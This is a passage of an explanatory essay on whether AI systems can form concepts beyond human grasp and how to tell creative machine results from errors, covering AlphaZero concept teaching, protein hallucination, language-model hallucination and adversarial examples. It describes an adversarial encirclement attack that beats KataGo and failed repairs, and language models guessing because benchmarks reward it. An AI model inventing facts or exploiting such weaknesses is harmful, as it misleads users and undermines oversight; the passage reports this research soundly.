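Making models more capable may not be enough to make their output more varied. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on eight creative tasks. The large commercial-scale models were clearly better at writing and reasoning but had no significant advantage at divergent thinking, such as listing unusual uses for a bottle. Hou and colleagues note that developers have paid much less attention to this skill in training. If a model gives typical answers because its training rewarded them, changing the reward may allow it to answer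 differently.

### Changing the rules

The closest test of rule-changing creativity in this research is *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematical problems based on distinctions like Boden's. In its hardest part, a model is trained on problems that a familiar method can solve, then tested on problems that need a different one. Reinforcement learning improved results on the first kind, but accuracy on the second stayed near zero in most settings. This supports Franceschelli and Musolesi, though newer models might do better. Even success wouldn't show that a model can go beyond human ideas, because people already know the methods that the test requires.

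FunSearch and AlphaEvolve found new things without changing the rules in Boden's sense. People decided what counted as a valid cap set or a correct matrix multiplication and wrote the scoring programs. In Wiggins's terms, the systems had a better strategy, T, for searching a space whose rules, R, stayed the same. OpenAI's 2026 results on the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann zeta function also began with questions people had asked.

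A cleaner experiment would be to train a model only on text from before a known change in concepts, give it the observations available at the time, and see whether it proposes the change. For relativity, that would mean using nothing written after 1904. Success would be strong evidence that training on human text doesn't confine a model to the ideas in that text. Failure would be hard to interpret, because the model would have far less to learn from than today's models.

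Much of the debate about how freely models should be allowed to reason doesn't depend on whether training on human text limits them to human ideas. A model that never invents a concept could still find a new drug or a faster algorithm by searching within existing concepts, so giving it freedom to search is useful. Such a model could also be dangerous, because a harmful plan can consist entirely of familiar actions.

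## Could a machine hold concepts that people cannot grasp?

If a machine forms concepts of its own, people may still be able to learn them. Much of the case for human oversight depends on this, because a person can't sensibly approve a step or follow a chain of thought that rests on ideas she can't understand.

"Concepts people cannot grasp" covers three different claims. A machine might have a concept that people simply don't have yet. Nobody had the concept of natural selection in 1700, although a doctor of the time could probably have learned it in an afternoon. It might have a concept that people could learn only with great effort. An example would be a definition with ten thousand conditions, which a person could check one at a time but never hold in mind together. Some computer proofs that mathematicians don't yet understand may be like this. Or people might be unable in principle to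 learn the concept, whatever teaching they received. Noam Chomsky compares this to a rat in a maze where the correct turns come at prime-numbered junctions. The rat will never learn the maze, because it can't form the concept of a prime number.

Teaching a concept to one person is enough to refute the claim that people cannot grasp it. Experiments can hardly ever establish that claim, because when a lesson fails, a better teacher or another ten years might have helped. The arguments about whether some concepts are beyond people in principle come mainly from philosophers.

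### Whether a wholly alien scheme makes sense

In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we can't make sense of a completely alien conceptual scheme, which is his term for a conceptual framework. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To have a conceptual scheme is to have a language, and people whose languages translate into each other share a scheme.
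2. A completely alien scheme would therefore be a language of which we could translate nothing.
3. To count it as a scheme at all, we would need some sign other than translation. The usual suggestions are that a scheme organises the world, or that it fits the evidence.
4. Only a collection of separate things can be organised. Somebody can organise a closet by arranging the shirts and shoes in it, but not by arranging the closet itself. A language that picked out separate things much as ours does would be at least partly translatable.
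5. A scheme that fits all the evidence is simply one that is largely true.
6. We have no idea of truth in a language that is independent of translation. On the logician Alfred Tarski's account, a theory of truth for German has to tell us, for example, that "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. The second half of that statement is a translation.
7. So we can make no sense of a scheme that is largely true but completely untranslatable.

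Davidson also doubted that partial failures of translation reveal different concepts. Suppose a ketch sails past and a companion admires the "yawl". Both boats have two masts, but they differ in where the rear mast stands. He may have misjudged the mast's position, or he may use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. We can only decide by assuming that he is right about most other things, so we can never fully separate a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs.

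The argument is weaker for machines than for foreign speakers. AlphaZero has no language, so step 1 implies that it has no scheme, yet it plays chess better than any living person. Its wins are evidence, independent of translation, that something inside it captures how chess works. That may not amount to having concepts, since an impossibly large table of positions and replies would also win, but it makes step 3 harder to defend. Even if every step holds, the argument excludes only a scheme that has nothing in common with ours. It doesn't rule out a language model that speaks fluent English but also has a few ideas nobody can follow.

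Thomas Nagel objects to Davidson's whole approach in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He points out that people with a permanent mental age of nine can't understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. Suppose everybody were like that, and a philosopher among them suspected that some truths were beyond them all. He would be right. But if an argument like Davidson's worked for us, it would also work for them, and he would have to conclude that his suspicion made no sense. Nagel thinks we could be in their position relative to some higher kind of being.

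A defender of Davidson can answer that adults translate everything these people say, so this isn't a case of complete failure of translation. That seems correct, but the defender has then conceded the relevant point that one mind can share most of its concepts with another and still have some that the other could never acquire.

In 1989, Colin McGinn called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to that property, even if the property is real. McGinn thinks that people are closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. He argues that introspection shows us our experiences but not our brains, that we can't perceive experiences by examining a brain, and that theories explaining what we do perceive there only introduce more physical properties. Because closure is relative to a type of mind, a machine that formed concepts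 differently might be able to grasp something we can't.

Daniel Dennett replied that the usual comparison with animals fails. A monkey can't understand what an electron is, but it can't understand the question either, so electrons don't puzzle it. People can at least ask about the things McGinn considers closed to human understanding. This is a real difference, though being able to ask a question doesn't guarantee that we can understand the answer.

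The physicist David Deutsch holds that people can understand anything that is understandable, given enough time and memory, much as a universal computer can run any other computer's programs. But a clerk with enough paper and a very long life could carry out AlphaZero's arithmetic by hand without learning anything about chess. Since a person can run a program without grasping the ideas in it, the comparison with computers doesn't show that people could grasp every concept a machine might hold.

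Nagel and McGinn make it believable that some concepts are in principle beyond human grasp, but neither shows that any actual machine has such a concept. None of these arguments applies to concepts that people could learn, whether easily or with great effort.

### Reasons to expect shared concepts

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, expects machines to end up with many of our concepts. His natural abstraction hypothesis (2021) has three parts:

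- For most physical systems, a short summary contains nearly everything that matters to things far away.
- People's everyday concepts are mostly summaries of this kind.
- Many different kinds of mind would learn roughly the same summaries.

Write X for the full state of a system, Y for something distant that it affects, and f(X) for the summary. The first part then means that

P(Y | X) ≈ P(Y | f(X)).

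A balloon contains more than 10²² molecules, but somebody across the room can predict nearly all its effects from its temperature, pressure and size. Any mind that had to deal with balloons would find those quantities useful.

In 2025 Wentworth and David Lorell proved that such concepts must translate under certain conditions. They considered two agents that make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables. One agent's variable must be a function of the other's if, roughly, each variable accounts for all the connections between the parts of the data and can be worked out even with some of the data missing. The bias of a coin qualifies after a thousand flips, because the flips are independent once the bias is known and either half of them is enough to estimate it. This partially answers Davidson, since the conditions don't mention language. But the theorem assumes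 that the two agents predict equally well. People worry about machines with better concepts than ours, which would probably make better predictions, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on AI safety, gives three reasons to expect a machine's concepts to differ from ours. There may be many equally good ways to divide up the world, and we may use ours because of human needs and human brains. Other concepts may be more useful than ours for a given task. Or reality may be very unlike our picture of it, so that a machine's concepts move further from ours as its picture becomes more accurate.

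The essay concludes that the answer depends on the kind of concept. A better image classifier probably won't replace the concept of a dog, because the features people use to identify dogs may be the best way to predict what they call a dog. Theoretical concepts can be replaced, as physicists have done with the ancient Greeks' ideas of matter, even though people still use the Greeks' idea of a dog. Concepts invented for one activity, like a pawn in chess, could also multiply in areas that people have never thought about. The division seems sensible, although it rests on examples rather than measurements.

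### Measuring whether models agree

Researchers can measure how similarly two models represent the same things. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's view that the things we perceive are shadows of an ideal reality.

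A model turns each picture or sentence into a vector. The vectors of two models can't be compared number by number, because the 17th number in one has nothing to do with the 17th in the other. Huh and colleagues therefore compared neighbours. They took pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and found each item's k nearest neighbours in both. The score is the average over all items i of

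|N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

where N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two sets of neighbours. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, unrelated models would score about 0.01. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16. That means the two models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten, and Huh and colleagues left open whether to call this strong agreement or weak.

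They suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are better at finding the best one, and neural networks tend towards simple solutions. They also describe an idealised world in which certain learners must converge. In that world, a learner judges the similarity of two things a and b by how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

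log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ].

If every event has exactly one picture and one description, these probabilities are the same for pictures and for words, so both kinds of learner arrive at the same similarities. Real pictures and descriptions don't match this exactly, and Huh and colleagues concede that a caption can't convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse, and that no picture expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech". In their best real example, learning which colours occur together, in text or in images, gives roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive.

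Later tests cast doubt on how much of the agreement is real. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two ways larger models score higher by chance. Their longer vectors inflate some measures, even when the vectors are random. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other, and two 40-layer models have 1,600 pairs to choose from, while two 12-layer models have 144. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, measured the resulting scores, and counted only agreement above that chance level.

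This correction removed most of the trend in global measures, which compare the whole arrangement of items. The correlation between one of these measures and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are becoming more alike in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are.

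Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. With only about a thousand pictures to choose from, two models may pick the same neighbour because there is nothing closer. The researchers kept the original test items but enlarged the pool of candidates to 15 million. The score for ten neighbours, comparing a vision model with a language model, fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Given a photograph of a car, for example, the vision model might find another car in the same pose while the language model found a caption about the same make. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

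The score held steady when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the pool, so the models do share broad categories. Longer captions helped only up to a point. The 2024 study's upward trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge also didn't continue with newer language models. Koepke and colleagues compare the models to animals with different senses, such as ticks, which rely on gradients of heat, and bats, which rely on echoes. They also quote Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we couldn't understand it.

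Researchers still disagree about how far models' representations converge. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found shared structure beyond close neighbours, though this structure weakened under stricter measures. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replied that the measure behind this result mostly repeats the overlap of single nearest neighbours. It also showed that Gröger and colleagues' correction for choosing the best layers can remove the global trend, which leaves global convergence an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers also don't agree on what the models would be converging to.

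These tests are weaker evidence about human understanding than they seem, because they compare machines with other machines, using photographs people took and captions people wrote. Huh and colleagues suggest that models might converge on human-like representations partly because developers want human-like systems, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Even full convergence wouldn't guarantee human-like concepts. If reality is very unlike our picture of it, every advanced machine might converge on the same concepts, and people might lack them. The shared broad categories do fit the essay's prediction about concepts like "dog", but the tests provide almost no evidence for its prediction that machines will differ from us most in their theoretical concepts.

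### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

A more direct approach is to find a machine's concepts and try to teach them to people. AlphaZero suits this because it taught itself chess. In 2022, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reported that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the activity inside AlphaZero's network.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that only machines have. They write this set as M − H, where M is machine knowledge and H is human knowledge. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task, and represent it as a direction v in the activations of AlphaZero's network.

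To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred in its search with a line it rejected. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's internal activity at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activity at the same step of the rejected line. They then looked for the v with the smallest total of absolute values such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

The concept must be at least as strong throughout the plan AlphaZero chose as in the plan it rejected. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality reverses. Keeping the total small leaves most of the numbers in v at zero, which removes irrelevant detail.

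This produced many candidates, and Schut and colleagues reduced them in several ways:

- They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. Any concept behind the disagreement was probably a late and advanced one.
- For teachability, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final one in fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
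- For novelty, they tried to rebuild each v from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from the same number of patterns in human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always did better, which removed 27.1% of what was left.

Out of 10,000 candidates, these last two filters would leave about 175.

The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each received three or four concepts that the others did not, with four puzzles per concept. They first tried to solve the puzzles unaided. Then they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculations but no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

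| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated to that same square. Several moves later it gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a plan that worked only because the pawn had moved. Players usually sacrifice a queen for an immediate gain, but here AlphaZero got a long-term advantage.

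The improvement is encouraging but uncertain. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Given this pattern of rises and falls, the ordinary standard error can't be much below 0.3, so the result is less secure than it looks, though still unlikely to be due to chance alone. The study also had no comparison group, so the grandmasters may have improved partly because the lesson prompted them to look for odd moves in general, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge.

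It is also unclear how alien the concepts were. AlphaZero combined the old ideas of provoking weaknesses and sacrificing pieces in new ways. Schut and colleagues' definition of superhuman knowledge allows for this, because it includes new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge. Their novelty test also compares games rather than what players understand, and a grandmaster may understand ideas that rarely appear in play.

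The study's main limitation is that the researchers threw out nearly every concept that failed the teachability test before they taught the grandmasters. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes AlphaZero's extra knowledge as "not beyond human grasp", which is true of the concepts the grandmasters learned. The study therefore shows that people can learn some concepts they didn't have before, but it can't show how many others they could never learn.

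The filter's 97.6% rejection rate isn't an estimate of how many concepts people cannot grasp either. Many of the rejected candidates were probably familiar ideas, or patterns that fitted only one position. A concept that passed could still be too hard for people, because the filter tested whether a younger AlphaZero with the same design as its teacher could learn it. The five concepts on which scores didn't rise might be too hard for people to grasp, but each was tested on one player with four puzzles at each stage, and fatigue could have produced the same result.

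Language models offer another way to study machine concepts, because people can ask them questions. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported finding verbalizable representations inside a language model, meaning internal states whose content words can express. If models relied mostly on such states, people could learn a machine's concepts without extracting them from a search tree. But the finding doesn't cover representations that words can't express, which are the ones in dispute. Image classifiers, for instance, can rely on patterns that people can't see, let alone name. A verbal label may also be only approximate. A state labeled "the customer is annoyed" could respond to a dozen other things as well.

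### Widening what people know

Been Kim, who co-wrote the chess study, argued in her 2023 talk *Alignment and Interpretability* that people should respond to this gap by learning more. She gives the example of *jeong*, a Korean word for an attachment that is stronger than liking, weaker than love, never romantic and slow to grow. A foreigner can understand it, but only by learning a good deal about Korean culture. Kim thinks people will have to extend their concepts in a similar way to communicate with machines, and that children may one day learn some of the new vocabulary at school.

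She argues for this partly because the alternative has gone badly. For years, she and others tried to explain image classifiers by marking the pixels that supposedly mattered, which assumes that machines think in terms people already have. In 2018, her group replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, and the explanations looked virtually the same. She also expects unwelcome surprises to come from the part of M outside H, so studying it would help people prepare for them. It might also contain something worth knowing in medicine and science.

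An audience member asked Kim why she didn't restrict M instead of expanding H, since concepts important for safety could still lie outside an enlarged H. Kim agreed that M and H will never be equal and that some things may be impossible for current human intelligence to understand. She wants researchers to choose carefully which concepts to learn, because they don't have time for all of them. Her reply explains why people can't learn everything in M, but it doesn't answer the question about restricting machines.

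A developer who wants to forbid a concept must be able to detect it, which already requires some understanding of it. However, a developer can restrict what a machine does without identifying its concepts, for example by rewarding only steps that an overseer approves.

Kim's approach is also slow. She says that coaches can spend weeks or months teaching players at this level one new thing. After their lesson, four of the best chess players in the world still disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half the puzzles. That is a good result for someone who wants to play better chess, but an overseer deciding whether a machine's plan is safe would need to understand it much more reliably.

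## How a creative result is told from an error

Three days after move 37, AlphaGo played several moves that looked like mistakes and were mistakes. In game four, on 13 March 2016, it responded badly to Lee Sedol's move 78, a wedge in the centre of the board. It played a series of poor moves between moves 87 and 101, and later resigned. Anyone who had concluded from game two that AlphaGo's strange moves must be deep would have misjudged most of these.

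AlphaGo's confidence was no better as a guide. According to WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016), Hassabis tweeted that AlphaGo's first mistake was move 79. Its value network still estimated about a 70% chance of winning at that point, and the estimate didn't fall sharply until move 87.

Lee's move is harder to classify. Commentators called it brilliant, but *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond, a professional who commentated on the match, went through the game carefully the next day and was convinced that the move didn't work. If he was right, it succeeded only because AlphaGo didn't find the correct reply.

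Experts can also disagree about a strange move after the game is over. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, Hassabis (2016) wrote that an early AlphaGo move in game five looked like a mistake but "could have been a creative and effective new move". Redmond compared it to the error in game four. AlphaGo won game five, but that doesn't settle whether the move was a mistake, because a player can make a bad move and still win.

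Surprise is therefore a poor guide to whether a result is good. Similarly, Hou and colleagues found that, for language models, their measures of novelty often correlated weakly or negatively with their other measures of creativity. Telling a creative result from an error takes a test that doesn't depend on how surprised people are or how confident the system is.

### What passing a test is worth

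Suppose a program produces 100,000 surprising candidates, such as molecules that might work as drugs, and 1 in 1,000 is right. A check passes 95% of the right ones and 1% of the wrong ones. Then:

- of the 100 right candidates, 95 pass;
- of the 99,900 wrong candidates, 999 pass.

So a candidate that passes has a 95 in 1,094 chance of being right, or about 9%. The check is quite accurate, but there are so many wrong candidates that it still passes about ten of them for every right one.

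A second check with the same accuracy, whose errors are independent of the first, would leave about 90 right candidates and 10 wrong ones. A candidate that passes both has about a 90% chance of being right. Each independent check multiplies the odds by

(pass rate of right candidates) / (pass rate of wrong candidates) = 0.95 / 0.01 = 95.

The odds start at 1 to 999, rise to about 1 to 10.5 after one check, and reach about 9 to 1 after two.

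If 1 candidate in 10 were right, passing the test once would raise a candidate's chance of being right to 91%. A strange result therefore needs more testing than a familiar one if strange results are right less often. That is usually a safe assumption, though by 2016 it was no longer obviously true of AlphaGo's moves.

Independent checks are hard to find. In the table, the second check still passes 95% of the right candidates, but it also passes some of the wrong ones that passed the first check.

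| Wrong candidates from the first check that also pass the second | Chance that a candidate passing both is right |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 90% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 15% |

The main problem with asking one language model to judge another's work is that they often make the same mistakes. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of many models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Approval of a strange proof by ten models may therefore be little stronger evidence than approval by one. A laboratory experiment usually provides more evidence, because it can fail for reasons unrelated to what the models learned.

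### Proteins that exist only in a network's predictions

Biologists have used "hallucination" for a method that deliberately produces things that don't exist. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues (2021), in *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination*, started with a neural network called trRosetta, which predicts a protein's shape from its chain. They gave it random chains of 100 amino acids, for which its predictions were blurry. They then tried 40,000 changes to each chain, one amino acid at a time, mostly keeping those that made the prediction sharper.

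This procedure searches for protein chains whose structures the network predicts confidently. It seems open to specification gaming, because a chain could produce a confident prediction without folding. The researchers therefore had to make the proteins to test whether they folded.

| Stage | Designs |
|---|---|
| Generated by the search | 2,000 |
| Shortlisted by score | 297 |
| Selected after inspection by eye, then tested in bacteria | 129 |
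| Well-behaved in solution, with signs of the predicted structure | 27 |
| Full structure determined | 3 |

The 27 successes are 21% of the designs that reached the laboratory. The rate for all 2,000 might be lower, since the researchers had already picked the most promising. Some of the other 102 might also fold correctly under different conditions. Of the three full structures, two closely matched the predictions. In the third, each half matched fairly well on its own, but the whole protein matched less closely.

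The successful proteins had amino acid chains unrelated to those of known proteins, so what the network had learned about folding also applied to chains unlike any it had been trained on.

The same study shows how much a laboratory test can add to a computer check. Before making the proteins, Anishchenko and colleagues simulated their folding with Rosetta, a physics-based program that had not been used to design them. The simulation arrived at nearly the predicted shape in 82 of the 129 cases. Only 27 designs succeeded in the laboratory, so at most a third of those that passed the simulation also passed the laboratory test.

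Later work improved on these results. *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies* (Wicky, Milles and colleagues, 2022) used the method to design rings and other symmetrical clusters. Seven crystal structures typically differed from the predictions by about 0.6 ångströms, less than the width of an atom. *Hallucination of closed repeat proteins containing central pockets* reports that 21,021 of roughly 28,000 designs passed computer checks with Rosetta and two neural networks, AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold. Both networks learned from the same public database of protein structures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent checks would be.

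One design error was also informative. Anishchenko and colleagues had modelled their proteins as single molecules, but many stuck together in pairs or larger groups. The network had apparently learned from natural proteins that do this, and had put water-repelling patches on the outside of the new ones. Because the researchers had worked out the cause, they could fix the error by replacing some of these patches, and the altered proteins stayed separate.

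### Invented facts

The more familiar kind of hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues, gives Kalai's birthday as an example. A DeepSeek model gave three different wrong dates, even though it was told to answer only if it knew. Three popular chatbots also invented titles for his dissertation.

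Kalai and colleagues explain this in two stages. A model first learns to predict text, but some facts follow no pattern it could learn. For example, a person's birthday can't be predicted from their name. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they estimate that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong when it answers, even if the text contains no errors.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If a model is asked for a birthday it doesn't know, it has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it guesses at random and no chance if it admits it doesn't know. Developers who select models by such scores will therefore favour models that guess.

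The proposed remedy is to tell the model how confident it should be before it answers, and to score it accordingly. If t is the required confidence, the scores are:

- right answer: 1
- "I don't know": 0
- wrong answer: −t/(1 − t)

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If a model is 75% sure, answering earns it an average of 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points, so answering raises its expected score only when it is more than 75% sure.

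A high penalty suits a model that answers medical questions, but not one that proposes conjectures for a program to check. FunSearch threw away any program that failed, so a bad guess wasted only a little computing. A developer can set t close to zero in such a system and encourage it to guess freely. Guessing becomes a serious fault when nobody will check the guess, or when the model presents it as knowledge.

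Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, connect new statements and false ones more directly. They use a mathematical framework from earlier work by Kalai and Santosh Vempala and say that a model "innovates" if it gives any probability at all to statements outside its training data. Suppose the true statements number at most K, and U is the number of statements the model hasn't seen. If nothing in the training data distinguishes unseen truths from unseen falsehoods, each new statement has at most a K/U chance of being true. It follows that

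P(an innovating model sometimes makes false statements) ≥ 1 − K/U.

With K = 1,000 and U = 1,000,000, the probability is at least 99.9%. More training data doesn't remove the problem as long as the unseen falsehoods greatly outnumber the truths. Within this framework, a model can be sure of avoiding hallucination only if it never says anything new.

The result assumes that the model cannot tell unseen truths from falsehoods. That is nearly right for birthdays, but a good theory lets its users tell them apart. A chemist can make a reasonable prediction about a compound nobody has made, and trRosetta's successes were chains it had never seen. Das and Srivastava also tested very simple models, which choose each word based on the few words before it, on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of new sentences closely tracked the share that judges did not accept as possible reviews. Das and Srivastava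 say it is unclear whether this holds for modern language models. They also suggest that feedback on a model's output could reduce hallucination without stopping innovation. Laboratory tests provided such feedback for the proteins.

### Patterns that only networks can use

The protein search adjusted an input until a network responded strongly to it. Nearly the same procedure, applied to photographs, produces an adversarial example, an image altered so slightly that people hardly notice, yet enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The classifier may confidently label an obvious panda as a gibbon. Most researchers at first took such errors to be simple malfunctions.

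In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT argued that many of them come from real patterns in the data. They call a feature f useful if it is correlated with the correct label, and robust if it remains useful after small changes to the image. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

and robustly useful if

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0,

where x is the image, δ is any sufficiently small change to it, and E means the average over images. A feature can meet the first condition and fail the second. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features really carry information:

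1. They took a labelled photograph, such as a dog, and chose another label at random, such as "cat".
2. They changed the pixels slightly until a trained network called the picture a cat. To a person it still looked like a dog.
3. They put the picture in a new training set with the label "cat", and did the same for the rest of the collection.
4. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, unaltered photographs.

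Most of the labels in the new training set look wrong to a person. Yet the new network identified 63.3% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for one trained on the original pictures and 10% for random guessing among the ten classes. In a harder version, every label was shifted by a fixed rule, so that anything a person could see in a picture pointed to the wrong class. The network still got 43.7% right. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that help identify real cats.

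This shows that an answer that looks absurd to people can rest on a pattern that predicts well. It doesn't explain every adversarial example, though. Preetum Nakkiran replied with examples, which he called "just bugs", that fool one network but are useless for training a new one.

In 2020 the philosopher Cameron Buckner proposed a category between discovery and error, which he called an artefact. He compared artefacts to lens flare, the bright streaks in a photograph taken towards the sun. The streaks come from the way light interacts with the lens, not from objects in the scene or a fault in the camera. Someone who knows this can use them to work out where the sun was, instead of mistaking them for strange lights in the sky. Buckner thinks that some of the patterns networks use are like this, and that scientists would lose something by discarding them all but would be unwise to trust them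 before learning how they arise.

In 2018, John Zech and colleagues studied networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. About 34% of patients in the X-rays from one hospital system had pneumonia, compared with only about 1% in those from another. A network could identify which system an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, partly from marks unrelated to the lungs. A network trained on both collections could therefore improve its score by recognising the hospital. This pattern was real and useful in the original data, but it provided almost no information about the patient, and the network did noticeably worse on X-rays from a third institution.

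Ordinary tests on new cases can miss this problem. Researchers often set aside part of their data for testing, but X-rays from the same two hospital systems would have the same marks and the same difference in illness rates, so the test X-rays need to come from other hospital systems.

### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Even success over many different cases can hide a serious weakness. KataGo plays Go far better than any person and had won many games against strong opponents. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. Their program does not play Go well in general, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo was running at superhuman strength.

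The attacker builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a large ring, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save, and loses all of it. People can learn the method. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo with it, without help from a computer during play.

In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, tested three ways to repair the weakness. They trained a new attacker against each repaired program.

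| Repair | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| Training on positions that contain the attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

Some of the repairs worked against the old attacks, but none worked against the new ones, most of which were variations on the same encirclement when they succeeded. The researchers couldn't reliably remove the flaw, even though they had a simple description of it, many examples and a game with exact rules.

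KataGo's other wins were real, and its judgement is still excellent in normal play. People who use it to study openings have little reason to worry, but relying on a similar system to detect fraud would be riskier because criminals will look for situations it gets wrong.

The weakness also affects how far we can rely on KataGo's evaluation of move 37. KataGo learned by self-play with methods descended from AlphaGo Zero's, so it may share some of AlphaGo's weaknesses. Without further training, Wang and colleagues' attacker also won a few percent of its games against two other strong programs, which suggests that such programs share at least some weaknesses. KataGo's favorable evaluation of the move is still useful evidence, but approval from a strong human player who examined the position independently would be a different kind of evidence.

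### Four criteria

These cases suggest four things that make a surprising result more likely to be a discovery:

- It passes a test that doesn't depend on the system's own judgement, as 27 of the proteins did in the laboratory.
- It works on new cases, including some from a different source, which the pneumonia detector did less well.
- Somebody can explain why it works and where it should stop working. The explanation for the sticky proteins predicted which changes would separate them, and the prediction was correct.
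- It survives people who are trying to break it, as KataGo's judgement of surrounded groups did not.

A result need not meet all four criteria. A formal proof needs only to pass the test, because a proof checker leaves no untested cases. For a drug, results in new patients matter more than an explanation, since doctors have often used effective drugs for decades before anyone knew how they worked. An explanation matters more when further tests are expensive or dangerous, because people can use it to choose the next test.

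The criteria also overlap less than they seem to. The patterns Ilyas and colleagues studied work on new photographs but fail under attack. An explanation can be persuasive but false, so it has to predict something a wrong explanation would not. Surviving an attack means little if the attackers were weak. KataGo had survived years of play against opponents trying to win at Go, but none had trained specifically to find this flaw.

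Move 37 does moderately well by these criteria. Fan Hui could explain its purpose, and Lee, trying his best, didn't refute it during the game. KataGo's later analysis supports the move, though not independently. Lee's move 78 does worse, even though it won him a game, because Redmond thought he had found a refutation.

### Where there is no test

No experiment can show whether a strange poem is good. On one influential view, its value depends on an audience. In 1982, the psychologist Teresa Amabile based a standard method for measuring creativity on this idea. Her method treats a product as creative to the extent that suitable judges independently agree that it is.

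People who hold this view conclude that there may be no hidden fact about whether a strange work is an error. The same machine-written poem can fail with one audience and succeed with another, and the verdict can change, as it did for the first Impressionist paintings, which critics mocked and museums now compete to own. In Wiggins's terms, whether a departure from the rules is productive or pointless depends on whose standards of value people apply. A machine artist then needs an audience more than a verifier, because an unpopular work isn't a mistake in the way that a made-up date of birth is.

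This view is fairly convincing for art, but it makes the choice of audience very important. In a 2024 study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, people without special knowledge of poetry read poems by famous poets and imitations by an older version of ChatGPT. They correctly identified which were which only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance, and on average rated the imitations more highly. But readers who were told that a poem came from AI gave it lower ratings. A defender of the audience view can answer, as David Hume argued in the 18th century, that what counts is the verdict of experienced judges over a long period. That standard is harder to manipulate, but it means nobody can settle the value of a new machine's work soon after it appears.

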